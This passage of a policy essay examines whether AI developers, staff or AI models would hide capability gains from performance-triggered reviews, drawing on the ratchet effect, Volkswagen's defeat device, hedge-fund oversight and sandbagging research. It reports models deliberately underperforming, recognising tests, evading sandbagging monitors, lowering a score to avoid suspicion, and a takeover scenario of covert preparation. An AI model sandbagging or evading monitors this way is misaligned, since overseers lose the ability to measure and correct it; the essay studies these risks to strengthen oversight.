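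Tips can also reveal problems that scores miss. Anonymous callers reported four Chicago classrooms, none of which would otherwise have qualified as suspicious. Reading scores in those classrooms fell by 6.8 points on the retest, about three times the drop in the randomly chosen classrooms. Four classrooms are too few to show how reliable tips are. But the callers knew things that weren't in the scores, and a developer's staff may too. A report from a staff member should therefore be able to start a review even when every result matches the forecast.

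## Whether developers would hide gains

The catch rates in these examples assume that developers report their results accurately. But if a good result can start a review, developers have a reason to hide their gains, and if they do, overseers lose the evidence the trigger was meant to provide. Economists observed the same problem in Soviet factories long ago.

### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and paid its managers a bonus for beating it. They also based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers who revealed what their factory could do faced harder targets from then on. Many therefore held output back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

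Martin Weitzman worked out how strong the effect is in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager earns 100 roubles for each unit above target, and planners move the next target halfway towards whatever the factory just produced. If he makes one extra unit this year and then returns to normal, he gains 100 roubles now but loses 50 next year, 25 the year after, and so on. The losses eventually add up to the whole 100. He comes out ahead only because later losses matter less to him than money today:

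share of the bonus kept = discount rate ÷ (discount rate + share of the gain added to the next target)

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, he keeps 0.1 ÷ 0.6 of the 100 roubles, or about 17. If planners added only a tenth of the gain to the next target, he would keep 50.

A higher baseline does not itself burden an AI developer, because it makes the next result less surprising and a second review less likely. But if the first review confirms a real gain and overseers respond with stricter safeguards for every later model, one good result burdens the developer for years, as it did the Soviet manager.

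The original ratchet applies more directly to staff. An engineer who tells her manager that AI has halved the time a task takes may get twice as many tasks.

### When hiding pays

A developer that cares only about money will hide a gain if:

expected cost of review > benefit of showing the gain + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs a developer $10 million in staff time and lost sales, and has a 30 percent chance of finding a problem and delaying the launch, which would cost another $100 million. The expected cost of the review is then $40 million. If the developer hides the gain, it avoids the review but gives up $25 million of extra business and faces a 10 percent chance of being caught and penalized $100 million, for an expected cost of $35 million. Hiding the gain therefore saves the developer an expected $5 million.

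| Change to the example | Expected cost of review ($ million) | Benefit plus expected penalty ($ million) | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | Hide |
| Review costs $4 million instead of $10 million | 34 | 35 | Show |
| Chance of being caught rises to 20% | 40 | 45 | Show |
| Penalty rises to $200 million | 40 | 45 | Show |
| Showing the gain brings in only $5 million | 40 | 15 | Hide |

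A rule-maker can change three of these terms. Starting with a short check makes reviews cheaper, random inspections and whistleblower protection make hidden gains more likely to be discovered, and the law sets the penalty. But most of the expected cost comes from the possible delay, and a rule-maker can't remove that without defeating the purpose of the review, which is to stop a launch when there is good reason to.

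The benefit of showing a gain depends mostly on customers and investors. When it falls to $5 million, as in the last row, the chance of being caught has to exceed 35 percent before the developer does better by showing the gain than by hiding it. That row could describe a model that the developer uses only internally and does not want to advertise.

Companies are also less unified than the formula implies. A team leader whose bonus depends on the launch date loses money from a delay but doesn't pay the company's fine, so a penalty large enough to deter the company might not deter her.

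### Five ways to hide a gain

A developer does not have to falsify a score. It could:

- delay a test until after a launch or a reporting deadline;
- choose a flattering baseline, such as a forecast so high that no likely result would exceed it;
- round a result so that it falls below the threshold;
- redefine the threshold when a model is about to cross it;
- keep the model internal, if the rule covers only released models.

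Each of these can also be innocent, because tests take time, forecasts are uncertain, and a threshold may turn out to be badly written. If a developer files its test dates, forecast and definitions before it trains a model, an overseer can ask about any later change, which helps to distinguish innocent changes from attempts to hide gains.

A developer could also avoid review by splitting a gain in two if the baseline moves. Suppose the trigger has a margin of ten points and the developer has a model 18 points above the forecast. It could release a weakened version nine points above the forecast, wait for the forecast to catch up, and then release the full model. If the overseer kept the old forecast for comparison, the second release would be 18 points above it and would start a review.

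### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how far a company may go to pass a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software, known as a defeat device, that detected emissions tests. It used clues such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

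Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the truth only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. The risk of such a large loss did not deter the people responsible, perhaps because they thought they were unlikely to be caught.

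An AI developer could get a similar effect without secret code by testing a model with less computing power or fewer tools than its customers will have. More tests under the same conditions would not reveal the difference. As with the cars, the overseer would have to measure the system in ordinary use. It would also need the power to withhold something the developer wants until the developer explains a discrepancy.

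The analogy is imperfect because Volkswagen hid a defect that buyers would have disliked, whereas an AI developer usually wants buyers to know how good its model is.

### Employees who hide their use of AI

Individual workers often conceal AI's contribution. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57 percent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. People may underreport behaviour they are embarrassed about, so the true share could be higher.

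Their worries have some basis. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,000 participants. People expected others to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and participants who judged descriptions of AI users did rate them that way. In a hiring experiment, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who did.

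A trigger based on output would miss workers who hide the time AI saves them. Someone who uses AI to finish by noon and takes the afternoon off produces no more than before. A worker who hides the tool but hands in twice as much work will set off the trigger, and then has a reason to give the reviewer a false explanation. Usage records from the AI tools would help the reviewer check that explanation, unless the worker used a personal account.

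Workers have less reason to hide gains from AI when their employer wants them to use it. The software company that told its engineers to double their output expected them to use AI to do so. Most overseers won't want to rely on every employer encouraging AI use, but they can ask employers not to raise quotas as soon as workers report a gain.

### Whether oversight made hedge funds more honest

Hedge funds offer a test of whether scrutiny makes reporting more honest or concealment better. In December 2004 the SEC adopted a rule requiring most American hedge fund advisers to register with it, which meant they could be inspected and had to document how they calculated returns. A federal court struck the rule down in June 2006. Many advisers then deregistered, although more than half of those that had registered because of the rule stayed registered.

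Dimmock and Gerken (2013), in *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds*, used both changes to measure the effect of oversight. They looked for suspicious patterns in returns, such as unusually good Decembers, when most funds calculate their managers' performance fees. They also looked for many more small gains than small losses, which suggests that managers had reported slightly negative months as positive. They then compared funds that had to register with funds that were already registered.

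Before the rule, the unregistered funds showed more of these patterns than the others. After registering, they showed about as many as the others. The funds that later left the register got worse again, then improved when the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, made them register once more. Foreign funds outside the rule showed no such changes. Funds improved more after registering if they were closer to an SEC office, or if their local office had more experience examining hedge funds, which fits the idea that the chance of being caught matters.

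Funds might have learned to avoid the patterns instead of becoming more honest. That is unlikely to explain the changes of 2005 and 2006, because the studies that established these patterns as warning signs came out between 2009 and 2012. It more plausibly explains the improvement after Dodd-Frank.

Hedge fund advisers faced a real threat of inspection. In the year after the rule, the SEC examined 321 of them, sent deficiency letters to 294 and uncovered 23 cases of fraud. Investors seemed to value oversight, since funds that left the register had large withdrawals.

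These results are encouraging, but the SEC's rule, unlike a performance trigger, applied to every adviser above a certain size, regardless of returns. A fund could not avoid inspection by reporting lower returns, but a developer could avoid a performance-triggered review by reporting weaker results. The funds were also exaggerating their results, while the concern is that AI developers will understate theirs. The study is therefore better evidence for routine inspections and record-keeping than for reviews triggered only by surprising results.

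### Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2"

The most revealing AI case is Anthropic's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company had practical reasons to prefer being below it, because its policy listed work to finish by the time its models got there. This included keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. In August, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of this work.

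On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models up to 15 July. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet" twofold. METR also read a private version and found it less confident. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

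METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, a developer makes 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, about eleven days short of the 24 months at the threshold of two. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate of the pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

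The public statement was literally true, and several facts suggest it was not an attempt to deceive. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to hide the figure.

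The August report contained much worse news for Anthropic than a factor of two. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. Anthropic also decided that it should have called the risk "low" in February, not "very low".

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, argued that the details cut from METR's work could help competitors, but acknowledged that cutting them made METR's conclusions harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

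Secrecy is a good reason to withhold training methods and perhaps the indicators themselves, but a weaker reason to omit that the factor might exceed two, since a competitor would have learned little from it about how to catch up. Whatever the motive, the omission rounded the factor down below a threshold and made a close, uncertain call look more settled than it was.

Earlier outside criticism seems to have improved Anthropic's disclosures. METR (2026) objected that the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators. By August, Anthropic was publishing an estimate of the speed-up and citing such indicators, though without giving their values.

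### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus, the document that a company files with the SEC before such a sale:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Faster because of AI, but by less than a factor of two |
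| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

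The last two entries are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind the research.

Even so, outsiders cannot easily check the determination. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. The material that METR could not publish included Anthropic's forecasts for future models. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

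The change from "not yet" in August to "met" in November could reflect real progress, a new way of applying the rule, or pressure from METR's findings, which came out five days before the second amendment. The public record does not show which. If Anthropic had published its estimate monthly, with a range, readers could have followed the change instead of seeing only two yes-or-no answers.

### Changing the threshold

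The August report also explained that Anthropic had updated its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. The policy used in the August report took effect on 8 July, a week before the report's assessment date for the models.

Mowshowitz found the new wording on AI research more detailed and harder to understand, but acceptable. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, because the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways the model might help.

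In the wording on AI research, using the higher of two baselines makes the threshold harder to cross, but counting expected progress makes it easier. The company used the provision on expected progress to declare that it had crossed the threshold, so the rule doesn't seem to have been written to avoid ever making that declaration.

Mowshowitz expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it is technically below it. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would write only weak ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made when a model is about to cross a threshold, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons why the rule should not apply.

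A simple safeguard is to judge each model by the definition that applied when its training began, and to publish its result under any new definition alongside. Correcting a faulty rule would then be easy to defend, and readers could see if a model passed only because the definition had changed.

### A stronger model that stayed inside

The August report disclosed another kind of gain that a trigger tied to public releases would miss. Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

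How surprising Model 2 looked depended on the test. On the AECI, Anthropic's general index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, an internal test in which models look for the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. If a ten-point lead over Mythos 5 triggered a review, Model 2's CoBench score would start one, while its AECI score would give little reason for one.

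Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic might have specialised the model for internal work, or held it back because it was too dangerous or would help competitors. Any of these would be a legitimate reason not to sell the model, but not a reason to exempt it from review, because a model that helps to build its successors can affect safety without reaching a customer.

Leaving out internal models can also hide a faster trend, as Mowshowitz pointed out about Anthropic. A trigger should therefore apply when staff first get wide access to a model.

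### Reasons to advertise gains

Developers usually have strong reasons to show how good their models are. Customers pay more for a better model, and investors pay more for a company that has one. Sakana AI's false hundredfold speedups and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts became public because the companies announced them.

Anthropic's accelerating AI development was a selling point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's business plan as centered on using AI to build better AI, and says the company warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed. Anthropic announced that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its newly merged code, while cautioning that people might lose control of such systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI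 development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in as it prepared for its stock market debut.

A prospectus also changes the penalties for hiding gains. American law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements or important omissions in its prospectus, and the people who sign it can be liable too. This liability may help explain why Anthropic's frankest statement about the threshold appeared in a prospectus, although companies also use prospectuses to list every risk they can think of.

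Developers have less reason to advertise a gain that could bring restrictions. A developer will announce that its model writes better software, but it benefits little from announcing that the model is better at helping someone make a weapon. It may also describe the same improvement differently to different audiences, telling investors about a dramatic speed-up and safety officials that it is still below a threshold. Comparing the two accounts is an easy check, provided the overseer allows for real differences in what the numbers measure.

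Advertising can also weaken the trigger. A developer that promises investors enormous progress could file the same optimistic forecast with its overseer, which would raise the baseline that results must exceed to prompt a review. Independent forecasts would prevent this.

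## Whether AI systems would hide gains

A developer can report every score honestly and still mislead its overseers if the AI system held back during the tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). One of his proposals for containing a machine far more intelligent than humans was the tripwire, a diagnostic test that shuts the system down if it detects signs of danger. Some tripwires would monitor the system's behaviour and others its abilities. The word's meaning has since shifted, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a fixed threshold, an ability dangerous enough to require strong and possibly costly safeguards.

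Bostrom also explained that a tripwire might fail if an AI realised it was better off concealing its progress. The AI could deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone before it was strong enough to resist. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, summarises a takeover scenario with a phase of "covert preparation", in which the AI pretends to be nice. A note in another part of the guide, *Superintelligence 13*, expresses doubt that tripwires would do more than stall a superintelligence.

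Today's models are far from that scenario, but the same reasoning could apply to a performance trigger. For a model to defeat one by sandbagging, four things have to be true:

1. The model knows that a surprisingly good result will start a review.
2. It prefers to avoid the review.
3. It can lower its score to a level that looks ordinary.
4. Nobody catches it.

Here, "knows" and "prefers" describe how a model acts, whether or not it has experiences. If each of the four steps had a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the model would succeed in hiding its gains about 6 percent of the time. Overseers can therefore reduce the risk by making any one step less likely to hold.

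### Models that recognise tests

A model could learn about a trigger from its training data, because developers publish their safety policies. To hide gains, it would also have to recognise when it was being tested, which recent models do more often than earlier ones.

OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks in simulation to see how GPT-6 Astra would behave. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original tasks, which several models had done as real work, the rate was 0.76 percent.

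Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test much more often in six environments designed to provoke misbehaviour. It did so in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 percent at Astra's maximum reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developer's.

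These rates count only what the models wrote down, so the true rates may be higher. But recognising a test is not enough to avoid a performance trigger. A model also needs a rough estimate of its developer's forecast and of the margin, whereas it could stay under a fixed threshold of 80 percent with that number alone. A developer can publish the rule and keep the forecast from the model, although a capable model might estimate it well from its predecessors' scores.

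### Whether models choose to score badly

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might hide a dangerous ability because showing it could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. It is harder to establish that any model hides abilities for these reasons unprompted.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes an early experiment in which Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, though it gave the right answers under other instructions. This shows that the model could underperform, but the motive came from the researchers.

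In a 2024 experiment, Apollo gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and let it know that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50 percent of the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) names three models that sandbagged in Apollo's tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently did so to stay helpful, a goal it had acquired in training rather than from the prompt.

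A test in *Propensities Please* (2026) resembles a performance trigger more closely. The prompt states that the model has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will lose some of their abilities. But the researchers also instructed the model to underperform covertly, so the test can't show whether a model would do so without being told to.

All these experiments clearly showed the model the consequences of a high score. Tice and colleagues, who adapted Apollo's setting for another model, made sure it had read the warning before every question. Real tests rarely include information about what will happen to a model that does well.

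The most relevant uninstructed case comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic had another model look for signs of sandbagging or refusal in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed the 20 rated most suspicious. In four of them, Mythos Preview had found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted an answer that scored worse, so a lower score can reflect good behaviour.

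Anthropic found possible sandbagging in one transcript. The model had obtained the test's answers and used them to produce several unfairly accurate entries. It submitted one that was less accurate than its best, reasoning that a near-perfect result would look suspicious if a person reviewed it. The test was pass or fail, so the lower accuracy did not hurt the model's result.

Anthropic pointed out that the model was trying to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to appear less capable. The example is still troubling for a performance trigger, because the model lowered a score that might have attracted a review. But it is only one case, and the gain was false. If models generally respond this way, a trigger may lead them to cheat by smaller amounts before it leads them to hide real abilities.

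### How well models control their scores

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Van der Weij and colleagues found leading models could do badly on dangerous topics while keeping their general performance. Small models do this more clumsily. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a test that psychologists developed to detect faked memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing, and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

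The small models in the study did not score below chance when told to underperform. They tended to favour particular answer positions, whatever the correct answer was. The psychologists' test for below-chance scores would be little use against a model avoiding a performance trigger anyway, since such a model would aim for a score near the forecast, which is usually far above chance.

In tests of whether models could carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview did somewhat better than earlier models, in line with the trend. Anthropic treated this as evidence against sandbagging because it doubted that the model could have adjusted its performance to fit the trend so well, especially without mentioning it in its reasoning.

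This argument gets weaker as models improve. A skilled sandbagger that could adjust its score precisely would also produce a result in line with the trend, so such a result becomes less useful for telling it apart from an honest model. On two of Anthropic's other tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed Mythos Preview, which did not fit the trend. Anthropic found this surprising but thought sandbagging unlikely. Overall, it was moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of covert abilities, though less confident than for earlier models.

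### Whether anyone would notice

Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the main ways to look for sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR's judgement also depended on answers from OpenAI, the model's developer, to a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

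That approach is less secure for newer models. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it did so without being detected, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 in reasoning of similar length.

These results measure what Astra can do when instructed, so they do not establish what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide reasoning that a task required, which may limit evasion to easier tasks. The company still concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's reasoning.

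One alternative is a probe, a simple detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research showing that probes vary from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they were not built to detect.

Unexpectedly good behaviour, like unexpectedly strong performance, can be a warning. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model cheat openly, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these problems. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

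### Gains that appear when noise is added

An unexpected gain can also help expose sandbagging. Adding small random numbers to a model's weights normally makes the model perform worse. If a model is holding back, however, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before it does much damage to the ability itself. The model's score then rises, which is evidence that the earlier score understated its ability.

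Tice and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

The tests covered models of several sizes, both when they were trying to do well and when they were underperforming. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when trying | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
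| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | Instructions | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Training | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Warning that a high score would prevent deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The last row is the most realistic, because the prompt told Mistral Large to do its best and only a note in its files gave it a reason not to. It got 66.6 percent of 30 problems right. With the noise that helped most, it got all 30 right and no longer mentioned the note's warning in its reasoning. For the comparison in the third column, Tice and colleagues reversed the note, so that a low score would prevent deployment.

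The ratio is biased upwards because it uses the best of roughly 500 noisy versions of each model, another case of the optimizer's curse. Even models that were not deliberately underperforming had ratios of up to 1.14. A classifier that allowed for this bias identified underperformance with about 96 percent accuracy, including in models not used to train it. But Mistral Large was the only model that underperformed without being instructed or specially trained to do so, and Tice and colleagues warned that noise might work less well on harder tasks, where the ability itself is more fragile.

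### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder trial with outside partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team trained two of the models to underperform on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which made it possible to confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

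In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging. To win, it had to rate that likelihood at 90 percent or more for both sandbagging models and 50 percent or less for every benign model.

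| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each model. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The rules rewarded confident answers, which probably exaggerated the team's estimates, but it had still trusted Cedar, which was sandbagging, and suspected all three benign models.

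The blue team was wrong about Yew because it used a bad baseline. Yew was a copy of the small model the team was using as a trusted reference, with added layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to do better and became suspicious when Yew didn't. An overseer whose forecast is too high could accuse an honest model of sandbagging in the same way.

Light retraining was the most useful method. The team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and measured how much its score rose on the rest of the test. Cedar's large gains revealed that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, which would have gained about 35 percentage points on the test where it was sandbagging. Entering Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain from retraining would have greatly overstated how much it was holding back.

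Some benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of models sandbag, and that retraining raises scores by at least 10 points for all of them and for 20 percent of honest models. By Bayes's rule, only about 9 percent of models with such a gain would be sandbagging.

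Noise worked much less well here than in the earlier study. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well, and the two sets of ratios overlapped so much that the difference was of little practical use. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

Although retraining could not reliably identify which models were sandbagging, it restored the full performance of both that were. That is enough for many purposes, such as deciding which safeguards a model needs. An overseer can use the higher score after retraining, whether the first score was low because of sandbagging or a poor prompt. A performance trigger should also use that score and compare it with a forecast that accounts for the retraining. Otherwise, a model that held back in testing might show its real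 ability only after release.

This remedy requires a correct solution for the model to learn from, which may not exist for open-ended research. Training Oak on other tests did not help, because it was sandbagging on only one test. A model could also perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and hold back otherwise. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Models that underperform because of a password may also be easier to correct than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

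### Whether a trigger creates the motive

Fixed thresholds already give a model a possible reason to hide dangerous abilities. Apollo's 50 percent limit was a fixed threshold. A performance trigger extends that possible reason to harmless abilities that no fixed threshold covers, such as translation.

The strength of the new motive depends on what a review can lead to. In the experiments, a model with a high score would lose its deployment or some of its abilities. An hour-long check of a scoring script threatens neither. If reviews of real gains usually ended in retraining or new restrictions, a model would have more reason to avoid them, much as the ratchet effect gave Soviet managers a reason to hold back output.

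Ordinary training mostly discourages AI systems from hiding gains, because it rewards high scores. A developer could accidentally reverse this by penalising training runs that set off the trigger. The model might then learn to avoid surprising results without reasoning about reviews. Developers can prevent this by keeping the trigger out of the reward. For the same reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to make their written reasoning look harmless.

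A trigger that responds only to high scores also misses sandbagging that isn't meant to avoid review. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back effort on safety work, such as searching code for security flaws. A model that held back on such a search would leave flaws in place while appearing merely mediocre. For safety work, overseers therefore have as much reason to review unexpectedly weak results as unexpectedly strong ones, although weak results will often be ordinary failures.

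## What a review does and which rules require one

A review has to establish why a result was so good and then whether the cause makes the system less safe than its developer believed. The cause should come first because a score produced by a bug can't be used to judge whether the system has dangerous abilities.

### The steps of a review

A full review of a surprising test score could run as follows.

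| Step | Who acts | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | The testing team, which gives copies to someone outside it | An outsider could rerun the test exactly |
| Repeat the result | The testing team, with fresh questions | The score holds up or falls back within the margin |
| Test for error and cheating | Staff who neither built nor tested the model | They have explained or rescored every suspect run |
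| Attribute the gain | The same staff, helped by the developers | Every known cause has a share, and the remainder is on record |
| Rerun danger tests | The safety team | Every finding that the gain puts in doubt has a new result |
| Compare with the safety argument | The safety team and an outside reader | They have marked each claim as sound, broken or unknown |
| Continue, restrict or pause | Someone who can stop a release and isn't judged on its date | A written decision with reasons |

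A review starts by saving the model's weights, the transcripts, the scoring program and the forecast as the developer filed it. An engineer may fix a scoring bug within an hour, and without the original records nobody could show how much the bug had changed the score.

In the earlier example, a model scored 72 when its developer had forecast 50, with a margin of ten points. Suppose it scores 69 on fresh questions, so three points were luck or leaked answers. Staff then find runs that exploited the scoring program and count them as failures, which lowers the score to 66. That is still more than ten points above the forecast, so the review continues.

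The model also had more computing time and better tools than the forecast assumed. To separate these causes, the reviewers run the test four ways:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old computing time | 60 | 62 |
| Extra computing time | 63 | 66 |

The extra computing time adds three points with the old tools and four with the new ones, while the new tools add two points without the extra time and three with it. Averaging gives 3.5 points for computing time and 2.5 for tools. Of the original 22-point surprise, three points therefore came from luck or leakage, three from cheating, six from changed conditions and ten from real improvement in the model. The cheating needs following up even though it added only three points.

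Reviewers should run the danger tests with the new tools and the extra time if customers will have them, because an attacker can use an ability whichever part of the system supplied it.

A developer should list in advance which safety claims depend on which abilities, so that reviewers don't waste time rerunning every danger test after every flag. Suppose its case for release rests on three claims: the model can't carry out a cyberattack without an expert, a weaker model can catch its attempts at sabotage, and a filter blocks questions about biological weapons. A jump in coding ability puts the claims about cyberattacks and sabotage in doubt, but probably not the one about the filter. Because the developer was relying on these claims, reviewers should assume that any claim in doubt no longer holds until someone tests it.

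Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that most tests for dangerous capabilities are much easier than causing a catastrophe, so they are reassuring only while models fail them. He proposed pairing them with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one example, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test can rule out the danger, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should act as though the danger may well be real.

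Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own experts write the risk assessment. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's sales, and a designated safety officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

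Restricting a model can mean offering it to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or keeping it out of the company's own research. A pause can also be partial. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and that it paused some work and slowed the model's development. OpenAI acted on evidence that its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes as preliminary, and used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring of models' reasoning.

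### How deep to go

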